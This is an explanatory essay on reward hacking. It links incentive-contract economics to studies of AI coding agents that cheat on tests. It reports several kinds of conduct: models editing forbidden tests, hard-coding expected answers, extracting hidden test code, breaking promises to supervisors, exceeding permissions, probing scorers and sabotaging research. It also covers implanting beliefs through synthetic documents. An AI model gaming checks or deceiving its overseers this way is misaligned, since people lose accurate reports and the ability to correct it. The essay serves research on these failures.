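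George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) explains what makes a measure good enough to pay on. It matters less whether the measure and the true value usually move together than whether the actions that raise one also raise the other. With the same cost of effort, let v be the list of what a unit of each activity is worth and m the list of how much each raises the measure. A worker paid s per point puts s × m into each activity, and the best choice of s gives

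net value = (v·m)² / (2 × m·m),

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up. For the programmer, v is (1, 1) and m is (1, 0), which gives 0.5 again.

Suppose the programmer has a third activity, such as splitting one feature into several to raise the count. It raises the measure as much as real feature work but is worth nothing, so v becomes (1, 1, 0) and m becomes (1, 0, 1). The employer's best option is now to halve the bonus, and the net value still falls to 0.25. The programmer then spends as much effort on padding the count as on features, and still none on maintenance.

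### When pay drives out unpaid work

In this example, a bonus on the measured task is better than no bonus, because a programmer without one does nothing. But most people do some work without a bonus, and a bonus for only part of it can make them neglect the rest. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) recount Holmström and Milgrom's example of a teacher. Paying her by her pupils' standardised test scores may take time away from teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better.

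Suppose the teacher is happy to do one unit of work in total, and her disutility from doing more is half the square of the excess. She divides her effort between test preparation (a) and problem-solving (b), and the value of her teaching is √a + √b, so extra effort on either part adds more value when she has done little of it. On a fixed salary she does one unit and has no reason to prefer either part. If the school asks for an even split, it gets √0.5 + √0.5, or 1.41.

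Any bonus on test scores, however small, makes an hour of preparation pay better than an hour of problem-solving, so b drops to zero. The teacher also works longer, but not enough to make up for it. The best possible bonus, about 0.42 per unit, yields a net value of only 1.10. The school would get 1.61 if it could reward both parts, but it can't, so it does best to pay no bonus.

The switch is this abrupt because the teacher has no preference about which part she does. A teacher who cared about problem-solving would give up less of it.

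### Teachers who changed the answers

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt reported evidence of cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They looked for classes whose test scores rose sharply and then fell back the next year, and in which many pupils had given the same suspicious run of answers. A teacher who fills in or corrects answer sheets tends to leave both signs. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary school classrooms each year, and that the amount of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

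The school authorities later retested some classes under closer supervision, and the results separated two groups that the first test could not distinguish. Scores fell sharply in the classes that Jacob and Levitt suspected of cheating, but held up in classes where good teaching seemed to explain the gains.

Altering an answer sheet corresponds to the third activity in Baker's model because it raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. It could have less effect on the Rwandan bonus because pupils' test results were only part of the ranking.

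### Contracts with gaps

An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People can almost never write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same limits apply to the reward functions that developers write for AI systems. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. They conclude that mistakes in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

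One lesson they take from the multitask model is that developers should sometimes reward a measurable goal less strongly than they could. A self-driving car with a strong reward for speed and a weak, unreliable one for letting other drivers in will tend not to let them in. Developers could also do the equivalent of selling the firm to the agent. For example, a system that tags photographs for a social network might earn reward partly from the network's growth, revenue and press coverage. That would cover many things a narrow test leaves out, but such results arrive slowly and depend on thousands of other causes. A test that runs in seconds gives much more usable information about a single tag.

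Human contracts work because people fill in their gaps. If someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in the way, the worker walks round it. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she knows that other people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult outside norms in this way. They don't recommend building in a fixed list of norms, because people disagree about them, even in cases like the vase.

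Language models have changed this since 2018 because they learn a great deal from text about what people expect. It is still unclear whether a model acts on that knowledge when the test rewards something else.

### A theorem about finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026) go further in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, arguing that reward hacking is a structural result of testing and not a bug that developers can fix. They start from four assumptions. Work has more than one dimension of quality, the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are, the agent responds to the evaluation, and it has a limited budget of effort. They also assume that more effort on a dimension always improves it, with diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it gave each dimension the weight

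λ × evaluator's weight + (1 − λ) × principal's weight.

The evaluator's weight is zero for anything the test doesn't cover. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation rather than what the principal wants.

Their distortion index for a dimension is the agent's weight divided by the principal's. It equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and is higher for every measured one. Because the effort budget is fixed, the agent shifts effort from unmeasured dimensions to measured ones. The theorem states that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the principal would choose, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible one.

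But one of the paper's corollaries, that a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort, is wrong. For example, two dimensions might matter equally to the principal, with weights of 1, while the evaluator gives the measured one a weight of 0.5. If λ is 0.5, the indices are 0.75 and 0.5, both below 1. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in the ratio of the squared weights, or 9 to 4. The measured dimension therefore gets 69 percent of the effort, although the principal would want it to get 50 percent. With a fixed budget, only the comparison between indices matters, so a single index can't predict whether a dimension will get too much or too little effort.

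Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. If developers add checks only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of quality that the evaluation covers falls towards zero, and Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound.

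That last step doesn't follow from the model. Suppose that all dimensions matter equally, the evaluator's weights match the principal's on the dimensions it measures, λ is 0.5, and quality is again the square root of effort. The agent's choices then lose 5.7 percent of the attainable value when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, but only 0.5 percent when it covers one in a hundred. An evaluation with very low coverage causes little distortion because the agent divides most of its effort as the principal would.

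More tools could still make cheating worse by giving an agent more ways to pass a test without doing the job. The model can't represent this kind of cheating because it assumes that every activity is worth something to the principal. It covers an agent neglecting useful work, as with the programmer's maintenance, but not an agent doing the equivalent of altering an answer sheet.

### Is it inevitable?

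The paper assumes that λ is above zero, and its theorem proves that some distortion then exists, but not that the distortion is large. With two equally important dimensions, one of them measured at its true weight, the loss is about 5 percent when λ is 0.5 and about 0.001 percent when λ is 0.01. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how large λ is in real systems. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no experiments. The index also gives every unmeasured dimension the same value, so developers can't use it to predict which gap in a test will cause the most trouble.

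The comparison with employees also depends on what limits a model's effort, since a model doesn't get tired. Wang and Huang assume a limited amount of computation. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) makes a similar assumption, with each model producing the highest-reward output it can within a limit on computation. This makes sense when a coding agent has to choose between checking its work and adding features before it runs out of time. It makes much less sense for honesty, because an agent that has found a faulty test can report it in one sentence, which takes hardly any computation away from the code.

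Training can reinforce cheating because honest solutions are rare, much as an employee might cheat because honest work takes more effort. Under the basic equation, two answers with the same score keep the same relative probability however strong the selection is. Suppose a model solves an easy problem honestly in 50 percent of attempts and cheats successfully in 1 percent. If the grader can't distinguish the two, cheats make up about 2 percent of the passing answers. On a hard problem that the model solves honestly in only 0.1 percent of attempts, the same rate of cheating makes up about 91 percent of the passing answers. Strong selection on such problems would mostly strengthen cheating, even if cheating took as much computation as honest work.

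There is some evidence that models exploit loopholes more often when tasks are harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles with planted loopholes, and made the puzzles harder in five stages, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. The rate of hacking rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles. But the experiment tested models that had already been trained, so it doesn't show whether training on hard problems caused the hacking. The models may also have learned from human text that people cut corners when a task is hard.

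### Neglect and cheating in code

Many failures that look like cheating on tests are closer to neglect. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of how features work together. One program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because it was a lookup table of expected answers. AIDE, which generates candidate programs and selects among them, kept this one because it had the highest score on the visible tests.

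Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, each feature worked alone but the program failed when somebody combined them. The multitask model predicts this when nobody tests the combinations, but combinations may also be harder to get right. Even a large gap between visible and hidden scores is therefore poor evidence of deliberate cheating.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to isolate cheating. They used a language model to alter the tests in two existing programming benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. In some tasks one expected value is wrong, and in others two tests require different results for the same input. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any agent that passes has cheated.

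When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, passed 76 percent of tasks that involved repairing real software with many files, but only 2.9 percent of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. Some programs counted how often the test had called them so they could return two different outputs for the same input.

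These rates depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On short problems with two conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a looser prompt, but 1 percent of the time when instructed to stop and explain any faulty test instead. On the software repairs, Zhong and colleagues also let agents hand a faulty task back to a human, which cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but worsened performance on the ordinary, solvable tasks.

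Ozer and Nti (2026) tested the same idea on newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small tasks, such as recognising palindromes, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also that a task counted as accepted when all its tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

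| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | none to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | none to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The agents rarely cheated out of ignorance. Two language models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol itself, judged the agents' reasoning and agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in 97 percent of the cheating attempts. In about a third of the attempts, the agent called its approach a hack or cheating. Stated principles didn't predict behaviour either. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it earlier.

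Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. With that sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. They conclude that the models could behave honestly but differed in how they resolved the conflict when nobody had told them how. This supports Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's emphasis on implied terms. Before that, the two Claude models had supplied the missing term themselves, while the other five had treated the acceptance test as the real contract, as many contractors would. The result also makes the high cheating rates somewhat less alarming, because an agent told that passing the tests is the condition for acceptance has some excuse for passing them, though less for hiding how it did so.

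The zeros don't establish a fixed property of the Claude models. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 short ImpossibleBench tasks that had one wrong value, Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. None of the three passed a task with two conflicting tests, where a single special case can't satisfy both.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Sonnet 5.5 went from 0 to 43 percent. Ozer and Nti's agents finished by submitting a report, which gave them an obvious place to raise the problem, whereas Ghosh's sessions ended as soon as the code passed. A wrong answer is also easier to recognise in a palindrome test than in an algorithm puzzle. Neither study varied these features separately, so the cause is unknown.

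Ghosh's records are also relevant to whether models cheat to save effort, because they suggest that cheating wasn't a last resort after repeated failures. In 16 of the 55 cheats by the three models, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of failed test runs in a row didn't distinguish the sessions that ended in cheating from the others. Ozer and Nti did find, in an unplanned analysis, that cheating rose from 68 to 86 percent among three models when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. But a prompt that describes failure is different from a real run of failures, and it may increase cheating by signalling that passing matters more than anything else.

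### Whether cheating is getting more common

Evidence conflicts on whether reward hacking is becoming more common. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant change over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. It also found far more hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only 9 of its 154 problems were ambiguous. The study could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks as models learned to solve the easier ones honestly. One would expect such a shift if models cheat mainly on tasks they rarely solve honestly.

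Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, ran its own tests and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared coding benchmark scores under the usual set-up, where agents could access known fixes, with scores under a stricter one. The pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.2 to 82.0 percent. Cursor found much larger gaps for newer models than for older ones, except among OpenAI's GPT models. It competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but it reported that its own model had the largest gap on one of the benchmarks.

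Cheating made one measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol nearly meaningless. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because excluding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

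METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case the model hid code in a trial submission, and the code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, though it noted that prompts and task wording can influence the rate. It did not consider any of the three estimates robust. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR said it had not changed its conclusions as a result.

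The 11.3-hour figure may understate what the model can do, because it counts cheating as failure even on tasks the model could have completed. The 270-hour figure counts cheating as success, so it includes work the model never did. When a model often cheats, its test score no longer measures ability alone, and the tester has to decide how much the cheating should count.

METR's work also suggests that AI agents can investigate the scorer itself. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

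After that incident, OpenAI built a test to check whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Sonnet 5.5's different results in two similar experiments are a good reason to take that caution seriously.

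Low rates of misbehaviour are also hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

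## What the selected system comes to pursue

Different aims can produce the same high-scoring behaviour, so a selection signal can't always determine which one a system learns. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on a good set of tests, and the agent learns to write programs that pass. It may be trying to write working programs or trying to get a high score, and on those tests both aims lead to the same code. Stronger selection doesn't favour either aim, so which one the agent learns depends on where the model started and what is easy for it to learn.

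### Four aims that earn the same score

The developer hopes for an agent that tries to write working programs and would keep trying even if the tests were faulty or missing.

An agent may instead have learned a set of local habits, such as checking for an empty list or copying the style of the surrounding code. Each habit led to good scores in some kind of situation, and the agent repeats it in similar ones. The habits do not serve a single overall goal, although the agent may appear to have one as long as its tasks resemble those it trained on.

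An agent could also seek reward for its own sake. It works out what the grader will score highly and does that. For example, it tries to write a working program only because the grader checks whether the program works.

Finally, an agent may seek reward as a means to something else. It might have an unrelated goal and expect its developers to retrain it if it scores low, or release it if it scores high. Christiano's influence-seeking policy is an example.

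A real system can combine these aims. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agent is a simple example of a system learning an aim its developers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels at random, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running right and still jumped over obstacles competently.

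Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for the wrong goal. One formal definition has two conditions. The agent must get a low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there must be more probable if it is pursuing some reward function than if it is following a fixed rule with no goal. The comparison averages over many possible reward functions and rules, weighted by how plausible each seemed beforehand. The result depends on those weights, and the calculation is practical only in very small environments.

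Measuring what the agent pursues also requires a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a program that just moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, so it is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. The agent also ran straight past coins it could have collected.

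The agent learned to run right because running right and seeking the coin earned the same score in training, so a developer can try to make their training scores differ. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A rough calculation shows how such a small change could matter. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident 55 percent of the time, it loses an average of 4.5 points on each level with a random coin, or 0.09 points per level across all of training. Under the basic equation, that difference multiplies the probability of coin-seeking relative to running right by about 1.1 when selection is weak (b = 1), but by 90 when it is strong (b = 50).

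An agent doesn't need to see every case in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at different spots in a region near the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent can thus keep following a proxy even when doing so already reduces its reward.

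In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had given it no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered. In a third game, the agent earned points by opening chests, which required keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had come to pursue keys, which had only ever been a means to reward.

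Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn proxies that are easier to recognise than the real goal or that appear more often. In CoinRun, they found that the part of the system that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the part that predicted reward, so one network may not have a single aim.

### Turner's argument

The CoinRun agent pursued neither the coin nor reward. Turner argued in 2022 that we should generally expect agents trained with reinforcement learning not to pursue reward, or at least those trained with the policy-gradient methods he was writing about. Group relative policy optimization belongs to this family of methods.

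Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network processes information about rubbish, bins and the position of its arm. Pressing the button strengthens whatever processing led to the action. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button. On this view, reward shapes how the robot makes decisions without becoming its goal.

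Selecting agents for getting reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training room is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects just as much as agents that want reward. Some people object that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that the same argument implies that people mainly want to leave descendants, because evolution selected our ancestors for doing so, yet people mostly pursue other things.

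Others appeal to theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the best policy for any reward function. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything many times. A robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so a real robot may never discover how rewarding the button is.

Turner thought that a capable robot might deliberately avoid the button. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it may foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead and leave rubbish on the floor. He believed people usually avoid stimulating their own reward circuits for the same reason. He still expected intelligent agents to have some desire for reward, but a weaker one than their desire for the things that had led to reward.

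The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something need not produce agents that pursue it, but it doesn't show how often it will. The comparison is also weaker for language models, because they have already read about reward and training could strengthen their thoughts about it. Evolution couldn't do the same with genetic fitness, since our ancestors had no concept of it.

### Learners that do track reward

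Some systems clearly choose actions by their predicted reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through possible moves and favours those with the best estimated chance of winning, which is what it is rewarded for. Turner had limited his claim to methods without this kind of planning. Critics replied that the claim can fail even with this limit, because a method without planning can still train a network that learns to plan or to track reward by itself.

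One example is a choice between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. If that is the left lever, a simple network learns to pull it, and if the rewarding lever then switches, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training changes it. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input can instead be trained on many games in which the rewarding lever switches. It learns to change levers after a few failures in a row, and it can do this after training has stopped and its parameters are fixed.

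Ordinary probability can determine how many failures a player should see before changing levers. Suppose the good lever fails 10 percent of the time, the bad one fails 90 percent of the time, and the chance that they have just swapped is 1 in 1,000. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a swap by nine. The odds are about 0.7 to 1 after three failures and 6.6 to 1 after four, so an ideal player would change levers after the fourth.

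When the reward moves to the other lever, this network follows the reward. The training method never represented reward as a goal, but it produced a system that pursues reward within the game. The network could learn this only because it received its rewards as input and because the levers swapped during training. Language models usually don't receive their scores as input, although a coding agent that runs the tests and reads the results gets something close to them.

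Turner later accepted that he had not properly considered what models learn about reward from pretraining text, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Models may even learn from this text that clever AI systems try to maximise reward, and then act accordingly. He therefore considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal.

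### What reward hacking doesn't prove

Many people took the cheating described in the previous section as evidence against Turner. He answered that the term "reward hacking" had covered two different things since 2016. A system may try to increase the score itself, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it, or it may find an unintended solution to the task, such as storing the expected answers to a test. Nearly all the observed cases are unintended solutions, and he had never claimed that those would not occur.

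A model that stores expected answers may have learned only that storing answers works. The lookup table in *SpecBench* and the special cases in *ImpossibleBench* could come from local habits, a wish for reward, or a belief that the user wanted passing tests. A model that writes "to get a high reward, I should do this" is also hard to interpret. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating phrasing from its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

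Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained Claude on a series of tasks with exploitable scores and then gave it the chance to edit its reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1 percent of trials, a result Turner cites as support for his view. This is good evidence that the model had no strong, general disposition to raise its score by any means. It is weaker evidence about quieter forms of reward-seeking, in which a model leaves the reward function alone and writes whatever it predicts the grader will rate highly.

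### Evidence that would separate the aims

The four aims predict different behaviour once circumstances separate them. The table shows what an idealised agent of each kind would do.

| Aim | A test accepts faulty code | The grader's preferences change | It can raise its score without doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended aim | Reports the fault | Keeps to what the developer wants | Declines |
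| Local habits | Exploits it if similar tricks worked in training | Hardly changes | Probably doesn't think of it |
| Reward for itself | Exploits it | Follows the grader | Does so |
| Reward as a means | Exploits it if a high score helps | Follows the grader while scores matter | Does so if it serves the other goal |

Turner's own test uses the last column. He would accept that he was wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that met his definition of a reward optimizer by choosing reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in many kinds of situation. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. It must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. He would want to see the behaviour in a model that had never read stories about AI, to show that it came from reinforcement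 learning and not from those stories.

The bottom two rows are harder to distinguish. A test would need a case in which a high score no longer helps with anything else, such as the last task before a model's permanent retirement. An agent that wants reward for its own sake would still try to score well, while an agent that used reward as a means would not. But the agent would have to believe that the task was its last, and it might go on behaving as before if it suspected a test. Højmark and colleagues use a definition of reward-seeking that covers both kinds, so their experiments don't attempt to separate them.

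### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about what its grader wants, and found that changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law required a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A model that does what its grader likes may similarly be assuming that users like the same thing.

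To rule this out, they taught each model that the grader and users have opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants style A and users want style B, and the other copy learned the reverse. A model that follows users will choose B in the first case and A in the second, while a model that follows the grader will do the opposite.

The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks around text, or two equivalent ways of building a list in Python. Neither option is more correct, so nothing in the task favours one over the other. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which served as a control because it has little to do with a model's ordinary work.

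The researchers instilled the beliefs by training the model to predict the text of synthetic documents, as in pretraining, partly because a model might not have believed the same claims in a prompt. For each belief, they described an imaginary world in which it was true, and a language model listed the individual facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and news articles. One, a script for a training video, claimed that programs written in the grader's favourite style passed 96 percent of its quality checks. The documents described what each authority wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it, because a model might simply have copied that behaviour. Each authority got the same number of documents and almost exactly the same amount of text.

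The main measure is the log-odds gap. If R is the rate at which the model uses style A, then

gap = log-odds of R when the grader wants A and the other authority wants B − log-odds of R when the preferences are reversed,

where the log-odds of a rate R are ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used log-odds because a plain difference between rates becomes misleading near 0 and 100 percent. For example, a rise from 1 to 10 percent and a rise from 45 to 54 percent are both 9 points. The first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by only 1.4, so the gaps are 2.4 and 0.36.

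### Testing the method on known aims

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model aims at, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about how to build a list, the model trained to please the grader used the one-line style 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it than when users did.

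The method worked less well for the model trained to please users. On three other sets of coding tasks, that model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that this model had learned its new aim least thoroughly. Both explanations are plausible, and the model had moved towards users compared with the original. But the result suggests that the method is better for detecting that a model has changed than for identifying which authority it follows most.

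### More training, more attention to the grader

They then examined four checkpoints of o3 from the training run without safety training and made 36 altered versions of each. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about broken promises, but uncertain on two of the other main sets of tasks.

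The task about promises shows why this matters for more than quotation marks. The agent needs a certain tool to finish its work, but it can get permission to continue only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9 percent of the time when it believed the opposite, a gap of 4.2 in log-odds. The earlier checkpoint's rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 0.75. Believing that the grader rewarded completion, rather than the opposite, therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the earlier one.

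The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents. The large difference therefore came mainly from learning that the grader rewards honesty, after which the model usually kept its promise. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often under both beliefs than it had before reading the documents, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent whichever authority favoured it. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second task, where an agent could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

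In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure even if the task got done. It decided that the tests would probably determine its score, planned to make the promise and then use the tool, and called this deception in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues chose the transcript as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way. In other tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints discussed graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please a grader in 39 to 42 percent, so a developer who relied only on written reasoning would miss some of this behaviour.

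### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to edit the tests. If that was all they had learned, their beliefs about what code a grader prefers should have mattered no more than before the training.

The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building a list rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another openly available model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have made the models more sensitive to graders in general. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi. Kimi's small shift is harder to interpret, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less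 relevant to a model from another company.

These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning produces only narrow habits. Learning something new about its grader wouldn't lead a system with only coding habits to change its quotation marks, or to keep a promise it would otherwise have broken. But the results don't refute Turner's narrower claim. The models followed the grader's preferences without trying to alter their scores, and the experiments didn't offer them a plain choice between reward and the task. Training could also have strengthened a habit of doing what the grader likes when writing code, without making the model value reward in itself.

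### How far the results reach

Most of the tasks were short coding problems, unlike the long projects on which developers would most want to trust a model. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and the o3 checkpoints did not have the safety training that a released product gets. The main experiments included only two released models, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. However, gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 points towards the grader, so some reward-seeking in this sense can persist in a released model.

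Models could usually repeat the implanted beliefs when asked directly, but they didn't always recall them during a task, especially a complicated one. Højmark and colleagues also adjusted the method many times before it worked reliably, so if it found nothing in a new model, the cause could be either the model or the method. Training on 9,200 invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The team considered several alternative explanations for the rise during o3's training, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for it.

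Chance differences between training runs seem to be small. Five repeats of one experiment, each with a different sample of documents, produced rates from 82 to 86 percent. The samples shared most of their documents, though, so the true variation is probably larger.

### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat may change in ways unrelated to its score. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When they used it as a coding assistant on the study's own code, it tried to sabotage the work.

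The model probably sabotaged a research project because learning to cheat strengthened other bad traits that tend to accompany cheating in human writing. A simple desire for reward doesn't explain the sabotage, since it earned the model nothing in training. Narrow habits don't explain it either, since it had little in common with passing a test dishonestly. The link between traits also fits the finding that the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, even though the model still learned to cheat.

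Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations like those in that training, but not when it was working as an agent. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about the cheats and picked environments where cheating was possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. It does show that training a system on a score can change its aims in ways the score doesn't measure.

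### Principles that bend under training

Developers might hope to avoid all this by giving a model good principles before reinforcement learning starts. If Turner was right that agents try to protect the values they already have, such a model might resist learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* using gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. They trained it to follow a written constitution with five rules, including never gaming an evaluation and not helping anyone cause serious harm. Two other rules were preferences for America and for certain cheeses. The original model lacked these preferences, so they made it easy to check that training had worked, and the trained models almost always chose the cheeses the constitution favoured.

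The models were then rewarded for breaking the rules. In one experiment, a judge rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests, but only if the requests were written as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 percent of new requests of this kind, up from 8 percent, while the models trained on a constitution did so for 60 percent. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. The rule against harm didn't cause the initial delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule learned just as slowly.

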